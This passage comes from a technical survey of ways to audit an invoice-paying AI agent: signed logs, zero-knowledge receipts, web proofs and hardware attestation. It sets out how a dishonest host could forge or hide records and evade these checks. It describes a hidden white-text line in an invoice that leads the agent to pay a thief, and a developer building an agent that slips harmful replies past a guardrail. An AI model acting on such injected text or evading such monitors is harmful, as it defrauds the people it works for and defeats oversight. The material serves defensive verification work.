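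| Adequacy of the specification | The agent splits one invoice into three payments | "Specification gap" (Gabbay) | Human review of the rule |
| Correctness of the proof software | A compiler bug lets a bad payment pass | No common term | Audits and formal verification |

Preventing one kind of tampering can leave another possible. If the approval service signed its answers, the contractor could no longer change 1,040 euros to 1,240, but could still discard a run in which the manager refused.

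### Published lists of exclusions

Several projects list what their proofs leave out, and each list covers part of the table. Gabbay writes that a certificate does not prove that the policy was wisely chosen, that the compiler is free of bugs, or that the proof system's parameters were governed correctly. All three belong in the last two rows. He does not list the origin of the witness, although he writes elsewhere that a certificate concerns "the supplied witness data". The contractor supplies that data, so the phrase implicitly includes the first two rows.

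Grigor and colleagues assume that the host is malicious. Their method can show that an output came from the declared agent, but the host can still suppress outputs, delay them or choose which ones to reveal. It can also present an old proof as a new one, because the scheme doesn't establish when a run took place. They use the term "host-independent autonomy" for a system in which the host has no such influence, and say their own system has not achieved it.

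The clearest example of the first gap comes from Raxion, a small project that uses the RISC Zero zkVM. Its first version takes an input and an output, hashes each, and proves that it combined the two hashes correctly. The model runs outside the zkVM, and Raxion states that the proof does not show that a particular model produced the output. Someone could type the input and output by hand and get a valid proof. Generating the proof takes 15 to 40 seconds on an ordinary processor, while a verifier that had both texts could recompute the hash in microseconds.

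*lean-tee*, an open-source project, comes closer to the certificates of the previous section. Someone submits an action, a policy program runs inside the zkVM SP1, and the output is a receipt that identifies the program, its inputs and its verdict. According to the project's front page, the host can read everything the program processes, so the data isn't secret from the host. The project also promises proof of a decision "without asking anyone to trust your server". That is fair for the decision itself but not for the inputs, because if the server submits a false approval, the receipt only proves that the program computed its verdict correctly from that approval.

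*lean-tee* also has a demonstration mode that produces mock proofs, and the quick-start instructions use it. The project warns repeatedly against using demonstration mode in production. An auditor who receives a receipt should check which mode produced it before reading the verdict.

For the last row of the table, *sp1 clean native* aims to prove in Lean that SP1's equations correctly describe the processor. It uses a formal model of the RISC-V instruction set as the definition of correct behaviour, and it relies on the correctness of Lean and of the language the proofs use to describe the circuits. Five proofs are unfinished, all of them meant to show that the system accepts every valid computation. An error there could make SP1 reject a valid step but not accept an invalid one.

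Gopalakrishna compared his design with five earlier systems for enforcing agent policies and asked whether each one ties the checked value to its source. Four do not address the question. He classifies the fifth, by Rhodes and Kang, as a "trusted recorder". Its security theorem contains an explicit term for missing records.

### Missing records as an error term

Rhodes and Kang use signed logs instead of SNARKs. They split the agent's software into parts with separate powers. A planner, which includes the language model, proposes actions. A Gateway checks each proposal against a *contract*, a document that fixes the permitted actions and the period in which they are allowed, and signs an "allow" or a "deny". An Effector carries out the allowed actions. A Recorder signs every event and links it to the one before. A validator program then checks that the log is well formed and meets five conditions,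 which they call invariants:

| Invariant | Condition on the log | A log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised start | All actions descend from one signed "allow", issued while the contract was in force | The run begins the day after the contract expired |
| Gateway evaluation | Each action points to an earlier signed "allow" that covers it, and the contract is still in force | A payment of 1,240 euros has no Gateway decision |
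| No effect after a refusal | Nothing that follows from a "deny" changes anything | The Gateway refuses 4,000 euros and a later entry pays it |
| Sealed order | Each entry has the hash of the previous one, the Recorder's signature and a higher sequence number | Someone changes 1,240 to 1,420 |
| Closed envelope | The saved inputs and settings for each event match their recorded hash | Someone swaps the saved bank reply before a replay |

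If everything passes, including a replay where the policy requires one, the system issues an *Execution Attestation Certificate*. The certificate is a signature made with the Gateway's key over the contract's identifier, the root hash of the log, a hash of the data needed for a replay, a key identifier, the verdict "valid" and a time. The operator can later revoke the certificate, which stops it from authorising new work but doesn't change the verdict on the past run.

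A certificate of this kind records the signer's opinion, so an auditor who distrusts the signer has to get the contract, the log and the replay data and rerun the validator. Rhodes and Kang list a zero-knowledge version as work still to be done.

In a prototype on one machine, the checks added only about 2.7 milliseconds, taking a single action from 4.1 to 6.8 ms and a batch of fifty parallel actions from 61.2 to 63.9 ms. A log of eight events compresses to about 1.1 kilobytes, not counting saved tool replies and model inputs, which could be ten to a hundred times larger for an agent with long prompts. Rhodes and Kang also tested the validator on forged logs, in 10,000 trials for each of two kinds of attack, and it rejected all of them. Each forged log contained a visible fault, either a write with no Gateway decision or a broken hash link. The validator cannot detect a payment that never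 enters the log, and the prototype tests did not include that case.

The theory deals with it by separating the conditions on the log from the guarantees that the company wants. The validator checks that no *recorded* payment follows a refusal. The company wants no payment at all to follow one. Whenever an unrecorded payment makes the difference, Rhodes and Kang count it as a failure of trace completeness, and they give that failure a probability of its own. Leaving out the exact cryptographic terms, their soundness theorem is:

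P(a log passes but a guarantee is broken) ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible part covers forged signatures and hash collisions. The term ε_tc is the probability that an action has no log entry, and ε_dep is the probability that a step used an input that nobody declared or saved, such as a fetched exchange rate, so a replay could give a different result. The last term, ε_clock, is the probability that the Recorder's clock runs backwards, which could make an expired contract look valid.

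Most papers would put these three terms in a list of assumptions, so including them in the bound is an improvement. If a leaked bank password leads to an unrecorded payment in one deployment out of a hundred, ε_tc is 0.01, and the whole bound is at least 1% however strong the signatures are. But Rhodes and Kang give no measured value for any of the three, and say that operational controls such as credential management have to keep them small. That is reasonable for accidents and outside attackers. But a contractor who wants to hide a payment will hide it, so against that contractor ε_tc could be 1. The upper bound on the probability of cheating would then be slightly more than 100%, which rules nothing out.

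The theorem also assumes that nobody has compromised the Gateway's signing key or the Recorder's, and neither assumption appears in the bound. On the contractor's machine, the contractor has both keys. It could use them to sign an "allow" that the Gateway never gave, seal a log of events that never happened and issue a certificate for the result. Better values of ε_tc would not help, because the theorem doesn't cover a host who misuses these keys.

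### Who holds the credentials

Rhodes and Kang don't leave trace completeness as a bare assumption. They prove a lemma that derives it from the way the system hands out credentials, the keys and passwords that the bank requires before it moves money. The lemma has four premises:

1. Only the Effector's credentials can make a lasting change within the agreed boundary.
2. Before each change, the Effector sends an event to the Recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
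3. No other credentials can make such a change.
4. Nobody has compromised the Recorder's signing key.

Every lasting change has a log entry that was sealed before the change took effect. This follows because every payment has to go through the Effector, the Effector pays only after the Recorder has acknowledged the event, and nobody else can fake that acknowledgement. The Effector holds the credentials, and the Recorder never handles the money.

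The lemma's logic is nearly sound. Premise 3 restates premise 1, so there are three distinct premises. For the lemma to be useful, it also needs an unstated premise that the Effector reports events truthfully. Premise 2 requires the Effector to send an event but doesn't require the event to be true, so an Effector that reports 320 euros and pays 4,000 satisfies all four premises as written.

The lemma also covers less than the assumption it is meant to support, because it covers only lasting changes, while the assumption also includes other external effects. Running the model five times and discarding four replies changes nothing at the bank, so those runs could be missing from the log without contradicting the lemma. The auditor does learn that every payment has an entry, but some entries may be for payments the bank refused, because the Recorder seals each entry before the payment goes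 out.

If the host is honest, all of this is manageable, and the lemma protects well against a planner that has read a malicious invoice and now tries to pay a stranger. The planner has no bank credentials, so it can only send requests to the Gateway. The lemma protects equally well against a buggy script elsewhere on the machine.

If the host is dishonest, the premises fail. The Effector is a program on the contractor's machine, so the contractor can edit it to stop waiting for the Recorder, or copy the bank credentials out of its memory and use them from another program. The contractor also has the Recorder's key. Rhodes and Kang assign leaked credentials to ε_tc, but the machine's owner doesn't need a leak to get them. The credentials are exclusive only in the sense that other programs on the machine don't have them, and the lemma assumes that the person who administers those programs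 will keep it that way.

The Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues, which requires a Lean proof for every call, achieves a similar result by isolating the agent, so that a proved call is its only way to reach the outside world. They argue that the contract then holds even if someone has hijacked the agent or the agent works for another party. Isolation doesn't stop the contractor from paying through their own browser, because the contractor is not inside the Airlock. Exclusive credentials can stop that payment, provided that the contractor doesn't have them, because the bank would refuse the request.

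The lemma becomes useful against a dishonest host once the host no longer controls the Effector, the Recorder or their keys. The company could run the Effector and Recorder itself and let the contractor's loop submit payment requests over the network. It would also have to ask the bank to cancel every other login and mandate for the account, because the first premise depends on the bank's settings and no software on either machine can establish it. Alternatively, the Effector could stay where it is if hardware kept the keys from the machine's owner.

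For a payment agent, this looks like the most practical way to close the fourth gap. It needs no proof of the model or the loop, and judging by the prototype, logging would add a few milliseconds plus a network trip. It works less well for agents with broad tools. Posting on a public web form or sending an email from a new address requires no credential that the company could withhold. The agreed boundary therefore has to exclude such actions, and the evidence doesn't cover them.

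Even for payments, the contractor could still invent model replies and discard runs it didn't like, but it could no longer pay 4,000 euros without leaving an entry on a machine it doesn't control. That should satisfy the company's own auditor on that point. A tax inspector who suspects the company would still have to trust the company's record, just as the auditor previously had to trust the contractor's.

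## Proving what an outside service replied

To rule out invented model replies and approvals, the auditor needs evidence that each reply came from the service named in the transcript. The replies arrived over ordinary encrypted connections, which leave no evidence that would convince a third party.

### Shared keys

Almost all web services use TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. When the contractor's software connects to the approval service, the two machines first perform a *handshake*, in which the service proves its identity with a certificate and both ends derive the same secret session keys. Every later message carries an authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the session keys can compute.

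The contractor knows that a correctly tagged reply came from the service, because only the two of them have the keys and the contractor didn't write it. The auditor can't be sure, because the contractor could have forged it. If the manager approved 1,040 euros, the contractor can change the reply to 1,240, encrypt it again and compute a correct tag. The service never signed the reply, so the auditor can't tell from the transcript that it was changed. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), a post by TLSNotary, an open-source project that builds tools for this problem, compares such a transcript to a screenshot of a bank balance. Cryptography applied after the session can't fix this, because someone else has to take part while the session is running.

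A *web proof*, also called zkTLS, adds that witness. There are two main designs.

### A notary with half the key

In MPC-TLS, the contractor shares its end of the connection with a *notary*. MPC stands for multi-party computation, a family of methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. A session with the approval service would go like this:

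1. The contractor's software opens the connection. The contractor and the notary perform the client's side of the handshake together, and each ends up with only a share of the session keys.
2. They encrypt the request together. The notary doesn't see the text.
3. The service replies. With only a share of the keys, the contractor can't compute a valid tag for a reply that the service didn't send.
4. When the session ends, the notary signs a commitment to the exchange. The contractor keeps the signed commitment and the readable text.

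The service receives a normal connection from the contractor's address and doesn't have to change anything. But the joint computation requires the contractor and notary to exchange a lot of data. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), the contractor uploads about 30 megabytes before the handshake starts. The upload takes around 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about one second at a gigabit.

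### A proxy that records the ciphertext

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster design, in which the witness acts as a proxy and forwards every message. The contractor has the complete session keys, while the proxy records the encrypted bytes but can't read them. After the session, the contractor proves three things in zero knowledge: that the session keys derive from a secret it knows, that this secret is consistent with the closing handshake messages the proxy recorded, and that the authentication tags on the recorded replies are valid under those keys. The proxy already has the encrypted reply by then, so it is too late for the contractor to change 1,040 to 1,240.

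The weak point is the network between the proxy and the service. If the contractor can redirect that connection, for example by tampering with internet routing, it can answer in the service's place, and the proxy will record the forgery as genuine. MPC-TLS does not rely on that part of the network being secure. The proxy also learns which service the contractor is using, and the service sees the proxy's address. A proxy in a data centre may therefore be blocked, since many websites, and a bank's might well be among them, refuse connections from data-centre addresses.

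TLSNotary measured both designs with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply, averaging ten runs on each simulated connection:

| Connection | MPC-TLS | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The project recommends MPC-TLS for financial proofs. Even 14.5 seconds per call would hardly matter for the invoice agent, but the software might not be mature enough. In its roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum Foundation team behind TLSNotary, scheduled a production-ready version for the second half of 2026 and listed full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused. TLSNotary may therefore not work with a service that has switched off TLS 1.2.

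### Showing part of a reply

Both designs let the contractor hide some bytes, such as the credential it sends to the bank, and reveal the rest. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the revealed bytes match what the witness recorded. The auditor can read "Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros" and "paid, reference P-902", with a blank where the credential was. If nothing in the bank's reply needs hiding, the contractor can skip this computationally heavy proof for the reply and hand over the key that the bank used to encrypt it. TLSNotary (2026) notes in a later benchmark that a single sensitive field makes the proof necessary again.

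A reply with hidden fields can also mislead, even if every revealed byte is genuine. Suppose the approval service replies with an amount, 1,240 euros, and a status, "refused". If a contractor reveals the amount and hides the status, the auditor might assume the request was approved. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which fields must be visible.

### When the witness helps the host

A notary that colludes with the contractor can sign a record of a session that never took place. The thesis *Collusion-Resistant TLS Attestation Protocols* describes the resulting attestations as indistinguishable from honest ones. TLSNotary confirms that the risk is the same in both designs. If the contractor runs the notary, the web proof is no stronger evidence than a log the contractor signed itself.

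Anyone who witnesses a session personally doesn't have to trust a notary. The auditor arrived weeks after the original sessions, so they can't do this. The company could run the notary itself, which would satisfy its own auditor but not a tax inspector.

Some records can also be checked later by fetching them again. If the approval service still stores A-7, the contractor can retrieve it with the auditor as witness, without a notary. The same could work for stored model replies. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user points out that the company's interface can return a stored response later, but only to the project that created it. An outsider could check the response by witnessing its retrieval. This wouldn't work for customers whose provider keeps no data.

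Another option is to require attestations from several independent notaries, so that the contractor would have to corrupt most of them. If each notary watches its own session, the contractor must repeat the request for each one. That works for a query such as "what is the status of A-7?", but repeating a payment could pay the supplier more than once, and repeating a model call gives a different reply each time. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would avoid the repetition. Grigor and colleagues list this among the ways to set up a notary, but the TLSNotary project says it isn't practical yet.

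### VET: from single replies to a whole agent

A web proof covers one exchange. Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) to combine such proofs into evidence about an agent. It assumes the malicious host described earlier and services that behave as advertised.

The formal model treats an agent as a pair, a *core* (the language model) and a set of permitted tools. At step j, the core reads the transcript and produces a text y(j) and a set of tool calls T(j). Each call records the tool, its input x and its result r. A trace is the sequence

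τ = ((y(0), T(0)), (y(1), T(1)), …, (y(n), T(n)))

A trace is valid if the declared core really produces each reply from the transcript so far, and the declared tool really returns each result for its input. A message m counts as authentic if it appears in a valid trace as a text or as a tool input:

L = {m : some valid trace τ contains m as an output or a tool input}

An *authentication scheme* for the agent consists of two algorithms. Prove turns m and τ into a proof π, and Verify accepts or rejects m and π. Besides completeness, the scheme needs soundness, which here means that, for every host H* with realistic computing power,

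Pr[H* produces (m, π), m is not in L, and Verify accepts] ≤ negligible

This formula guarantees less than it seems to, because language models sample at random. A model that usually advises holding invoice 18 can occasionally advise paying it, so "Pay invoice 18" belongs to L even if the model never said it. Grigor and colleagues add in a footnote that m must come from an actual run. The definition of L doesn't include that condition, but their implementation comes closer to meeting it, because a notary watches a real exchange.

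The paper defines a privacy property called *minimal disclosure*. It means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof about a chosen secret, such as the bank credential, that it couldn't already derive from the message and the agent's public description. Web proofs give minimal disclosure but not full zero knowledge, because the verifier reads whatever parts of the exchange the host reveals.

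### Combining different kinds of proof

The invoice transcript has six outside replies, three from the model and three from tools. Under VET, each needs its own proof. The verifier checks all six proofs and then checks that the steps are consistent with each other, for example that the request to the model at step 2 contains approval A-7 from step 1.

The composition theorem says that the whole scheme is sound if every component's proof system is sound, but only against adversaries that all of them can withstand:

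Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

The theorem covers only adversaries in the intersection of the classes. Suppose a notary attests to the model's replies and protected hardware attests to the bank's. The theorem then doesn't cover a contractor who can corrupt the notary or break the hardware. Mixing proof systems lets each service use the suitable one with the least overhead, but the auditor has to trust all of them. The chance of a purely cryptographic forgery is at most the sum of the six individual chances, which is still negligible.

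The verifier has to know which proof to demand for each service. This is the job of the *Agent Identity Document* (AID), a file that describes the agent's parts and how to check them. For the invoice agent it might contain:

| Part | What the document declares | How to check a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model name, the provider's web address, and hashes of the code that builds requests and reads replies | TLSNotary version and the notary's public key |
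| Approval service | Web address and the same two code hashes | TLSNotary version and the notary's public key |
| Bank | Web address and the same two code hashes | TLSNotary version and the notary's public key |

The hash of the whole document is the agent's ID. Anyone with the document can reconstruct the verifier, and any edit produces a different ID. If the contractor replaces the approval service with its own lookalike site, the web proofs from that site will show the wrong address. As with a verifier key, the auditor has to get the ID from the company, not the contractor.

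An AID declares components but contains no payment limit, so the auditor still needs to check the rule by hand or with a step certificate. If the contractor uses a step certificate, its equations have to include the commitments the notary signed. Otherwise the contractor could obtain a web proof for an approval of 1,040 euros and a step certificate for one of 1,240 euros.

### What Grigor and colleagues built and measured

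The implementation uses TLSNotary for calls to commercial language models. The simplest approach is to keep one notarised connection open for the whole conversation, but setup takes longer the more data the connection has to carry, and every request to a model must include the entire conversation history. Setup took about 9.8 seconds for a six-message session, which was also the practical limit. Grigor and colleagues instead open a new connection for each message and prepare the next one while the model is still answering. This cut the setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages.

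They compared these web proofs with direct calls and with a *TEE proxy*, a forwarding program in protected hardware that reads the traffic and signs what it saw. Each message had a 500-byte request and a 1 KB reply:

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web proof, 1st message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
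| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The paper reports a typical overhead below 3 times a direct call. That holds for a 32-message session with Haiku, which averaged 4.2 seconds per message, or about 2.3 times. But by the 32nd message, four of the five models were above 3 times, and Mistral 3B was at nearly 8 times. These ratios are somewhat too high because the baseline is a single short message, and a direct call with a long history would also take longer.

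The network conditions were also favourable, as the host had a 5-gigabit connection and a notary 5 milliseconds away. TLSNotary's cable figures show how much slower an ordinary connection can be. The notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran accepted at most 64 KB in each direction per session. At 1.5 KB per exchange, the history reaches that limit after about 43 messages, and a coding agent that reads a few long source files could exceed it with its first request. Grigor and colleagues suggest summarising old messages to keep the history short, but this doesn't help when the agent needs the long files.

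The demonstration, VeriTrade, is a trading agent that attaches evidence to each decision. Prices and market sentiment are public data, so those replies go through a TEE proxy. The trading decisions come from calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which contain an access key and possibly private prompts, so VeriTrade uses web proofs for them. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds with web proofs and 4.2 seconds with the TEE proxy. For an agent that trades periodically or pays invoices, keeping the key secret is worth the extra 1.6 seconds. VeriTrade also shows that the method works on a commercial model interface without the provider's help.

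### The invoice audit with web proofs

If the notary is honest, the contractor can no longer raise the approved amount from 1,040 to 1,240 euros, or replace advice to hold invoice 18 with advice to pay it. The proof also covers the request, so an auditor with the original invoice can see whether the contractor deleted the supplier's changed account number before sending the invoice to the model. This check works only if the contractor has to reveal that part of the prompt.

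The contractor can still make five notarised calls and show only the reply it likes. A notary could help by numbering the sessions it witnesses for each customer. Only notarised replies count as evidence, so the contractor would have to discard some of those, and the auditor would notice the missing numbers. The contractor could blame a few gaps on failed connections, but probably not four out of every five. VET has no such counter. The counter would fail if the provider let callers fix the random seed, because the contractor could then try different seeds without the notary and notarise only the run it wanted.

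A web proof shows that a particular server sent this reply to this request. It can't show whether the finance manager or someone else with the manager's password granted A-7. A proof that the bank's server reported a payment remains valid even if the payment later fails. Similarly, the provider's server may report one model and run a cheaper one, which only evidence about the computation itself could reveal. Intermediaries make the model harder to verify. Grigor and colleagues reached GPT-4o through another company, RedPill. A web proof of that call would identify RedPill's server, and the auditor would have to trust RedPill about what it passed on.

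### Providers that sign their own replies

These methods are needed because model providers don't sign their replies. If they did, the auditor could check each reply with the provider's public key, without a notary. The engineering blog meawoppl (2026) sketches how this could work with existing internet standards. The provider publishes a key for each model under its own domain name. With each reply, it sends a signed record containing the model's name, hashes of the input and output, a time and a request number. The contractor stores the record with the transcript, and the auditor recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

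Having the provider sign its replies takes fewer resources than a web proof and removes one trusted party. It would also suit customers with zero data retention, since the provider could sign a reply without keeping a copy. However, a single hash of the input forces the contractor to disclose the whole prompt or none of it. Hashing the fields separately in a Merkle tree, with a random number added to each, would allow partial disclosure.

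The blog also claims too much when it says a signature proves that a specific model produced the output. The signature proves only that the provider attests to this, as another blogger, vrypan, notes. A provider can run a cheaper model and sign the expensive model's name.

Some smaller providers already sign their replies. Phala returns receipts that cover separate hashes of the request and response. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every EigenAI reply that covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. As documented, this format doesn't mark where the prompt ends, so a contractor could end its prompt with "Pay invoice 18." and later present that sentence as the start of the model's output. The joined text would be identical, so the signature would still verify. Signing two separate hashes, as Phala does, prevents this.

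No major model provider appears to have offered signed replies by November 2026. meawoppl said in March that none did. In August, Flores proposed a standard provider signature in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (2026), arguing that responses carry no verifiable statement of what produced them. Nobody in the OpenAI forum thread could name an existing method either. None of these sources is a systematic survey, but Anthropic itself wrote in November that users cannot check which model answered them, in a post quoted by PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

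The reasons are less clear. meawoppl suspects that providers fear a resale market, in which one customer pays for a signed analysis and a hundred others reuse it, but cites no provider saying so. A participant in the forum thread suggested that signing keys would be hard to manage, because replies come from thousands of servers in many data centres, some run by other companies. The user who made the request answered that a separate, better-guarded service could do the signing. That seems right, and certificate authorities already protect their keys in a similar way.

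Anthropic has released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model computed a reply, which a signature alone does not. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its own products, so an auditor seeking evidence about a commercial model's replies must still rely on a witness to the connection.

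## Hardware that attests to the code it runs

Web proofs bring a witness into the connection because the contractor's software holds the session keys. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's owner, keeps those keys from the contractor. It can also sign a statement of what the processor loaded. If the invoice agent's loop runs in a TEE on the contractor's server, the contractor still provides the power and network but can't read the loop's memory or secretly change its code.

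Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In AMD's design, the chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives. In *remote attestation*, a distant party, such as the auditor, checks the signed statement.

### From loaded code to a signed transcript

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the procedure for AMD's chips. Other designs differ mostly in naming and firmware details.

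1. *Measurement.* A small security processor on the chip hashes the virtual machine as it loads, one page of memory at a time. Each new value covers the previous value and the page's contents, address, type and permissions. The final value changes if a single byte differs or if two pages load in a different order.
2. *Key.* The security processor derives a signing key from secrets that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture and from the firmware version. The key for old firmware doesn't reveal the key for newer firmware, so an update should repair a leak.
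3. *Report.* The security processor signs a report of about 1 kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the firmware version, an identifier for the chip, settings such as whether debugging is on, and 64 bytes that the loop chooses.
4. *Certificates.* AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and that key signs a certificate for this chip at this firmware version. The auditor should keep a copy of the root key, because a network attacker could supply a false one, and should check AMD's list of revoked certificates.
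5. *Reference value.* The auditor compares the measurement with a value that the company computed from the approved software. Every build has to produce exactly the same bytes, and a timestamp in one file is enough to break the match.

The 64 free bytes let one report cover a whole run. At launch, the loop generates a new key pair and requests a report containing a hash of both the public key and a random number from the verifier. The random number shows that the report is new. The loop then signs each transcript entry with the private key, which exists only in protected memory.

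The auditor arrives weeks later and can't send a random number at launch, so the company's own server has to send it. That server should check the report immediately, before sending the bank credentials, which should be encrypted so that only the attested loop can read them.

This hardware meets a condition of Rhodes and Kang's lemma about credentials that a contractor's machine could not meet without it. It keeps the credentials and the log's signing key in memory that the contractor can't read, so the contractor can't use them to pay 4,000 euros by hand. The loop also runs its own end of every encrypted connection, so if the contractor changes 1,040 euros to 1,240 in incoming data, the authentication tag no longer matches. The protected proxy that Grigor and colleagues timed works on the same principle.

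AMD's design doesn't guarantee availability, so the contractor can still stop the virtual machine at any time. It can't read the model's reply, but it can see which servers the loop contacts. If no connection to the bank follows the model call, the contractor can stop the run and start another. A company that releases credentials separately for each launch would notice five credential requests for one invoice.

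The contractor also controls the disk and could change the account number in an invoice file before the loop reads it. The loop should therefore fetch invoices from the company's mailbox over an encrypted connection.

### What happens after launch

A measurement identifies the code that started running. Asad and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the code is correct or whether anyone has compromised it since. If an attacker exploits a bug in the agent's loop an hour after launch, the measurement stays the same.

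Text can also redirect an agent without any ordinary software bug. Suppose invoice 21 contains a line in white type giving a new bank account for the supplier. The model treats the line as true and generates a request to pay 480 euros into the account, which belongs to a thief. The processor loaded the approved loop, the loop followed its code, and every signature is valid. If F includes the 500-euro check, it blocks a payment of 4,000 euros, but the attestation doesn't protect against actions that F allows.

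The measurement also omits code loaded after the machine has booted. In a typical AMD launch, it covers the firmware, the operating system kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's initial state. If the machine later loads F from an ordinary disk, the measurement does not cover F. The company can put F in the initial file system, or put a hash of the disk in the measured part and have the kernel check the disk against it. Neither approach covers the scripts that a coding agent writes and runs while working.

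### GPUs and loops on several machines

Large models run on GPUs, which need attestation of their own. NVIDIA gives each of its Blackwell GPUs a fused signing key and supports protected operation on up to eight linked GPUs. Its attestation service checks the GPU's report together with the processor's report against known-good values. The model's owner can then release the key that decrypts the weights. If the measured software also checks a hash of the weights, this is evidence against a provider that advertises one model and runs a cheaper one. (Cryptographic proofs of inference need no trusted hardware but take far more computation.)

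NVIDIA says that inference in this mode runs at up to 98% of normal speed, based on its own tests of one large model, Qwen 3.5, on its B300 system. Its table shows throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%, with the largest loss for short inputs and 128 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first word of a reply, but the table does not include those figures. This delay matters for agents because they often make many short calls, and NVIDIA says the added encryption slows small pieces of work most.

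The invoice agent might use one machine for the loop, another for the approval service and a third for the model. Each report covers only one machine. The loop can check the other machines' reports before it connects to them, and the auditor can rely on those checks because the loop's attested code performs them.

However, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection, and none prevented relay attacks (summarised in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). In these attacks, a client verifies a genuine server but sends its data to another machine. The flaw affected products including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

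Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that silently diverting a connection is a threat only if the other machine is open to physical attack, since two machines with the same measurement run the same code. That is reasonable for a service that only has to keep data secret, but it isn't enough for evidence. The contractor could launch its own copy of the approval service and make itself the finance manager. The measurement would match because it doesn't cover user accounts. The company therefore has to publish the key of the particular approval service it uses, and the loop has to check that key as well as the code.

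### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of attestation for agents. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and can block them. Developers who offer an agent online may say it has one, but users can't check, and they can't inspect the agent because developers want to keep their prompts secret.

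The design separates the public part from the private part. A wrapper program f contains the open-source guardrail. The TEE loads and measures f, and f then loads the developer's private agent as secret data. Every input, reply and tool call passes through f. When the agent gives a response r to an input x, the TEE signs a document that contains the measurement of f and the value

d = Hash(x, r)

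The user recomputes the measurement from the public source code and the hash from the conversation. If both match and the signature is valid, the guardrail ran on this exchange, and the user has learned nothing about the agent's prompts.

Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. Amazon's software measures the code and Amazon certifies the result, so users have to trust Amazon. The agent called GPT-5.1 through its standard external API. The wrapper can require the genuine server's certificate to prevent anyone from substituting another server, but users still have to decide whether to trust the provider that runs it.

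In simulated attacks, the team altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification failed every time. This was the expected result, since each change affects something that the TEE had hashed or signed. The time measurements are more informative:

| Task | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
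| Agent's reply, content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply, fact-check test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the two content-safety rows, but all four rows average 30%. The individual timings varied a lot, so 34% is only a rough guide. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the network proxies that traffic must pass through. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5.

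The rental cost rose much more than the response time. The enclave has to keep a whole operating system in memory, so the test used a machine that costs $0.192 an hour. A small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour. The enclave machine is therefore 18.5 times as expensive, at about $140 a month instead of $8. The difference is trivial for an agent that pays invoices, but it could matter to a hobbyist who runs a free chatbot.

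Jin and colleagues stress that a valid proof does not show that an agent is safe, because guardrails make mistakes. In the team's tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, missed 46% of the unsafe cases. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and build an agent that gets harmful replies past it, such as a financial news agent that misleads its users despite having a valid proof. A bug in the wrapper could also let the agent bypass the guardrail, for instance by running its own commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not executable code, and advise users to insist on guardrails that the research community considers good.

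The version connected to the messaging service Telegram has another gap. It hashes the response but not x, so a developer could present an attested "Yes, go ahead" as the answer to a different question. Including x, as the general design does, would fix this.

A payment limit avoids some of these problems, because no wording in the input can make a numerical comparison treat 1,240 as less than 501. The method therefore seems better suited to hard rules on tool calls than to judgements about text. It would also give the invoice company evidence that F ran with its check in place, which is much of what a zkVM offers, and signing would take about a tenth of a second. Unlike a zkVM proof, however, this evidence is only reliable if the chip's secret hasn't leaked.

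### TRACE, a common format for the evidence

Each of these systems has its own evidence format. In August 2026 OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing for AI, announced a shared format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). The Linux Foundation will govern it, and AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute are founding collaborators.

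A TRACE record links the hardware environment, the software that ran, the policies that applied, the sensitivity labels on the data and the tools that the agent used. It combines existing standards instead of inventing new cryptography:

| Standard | Role |
|---|---|
| EAT | The signed envelope for the individual claims |
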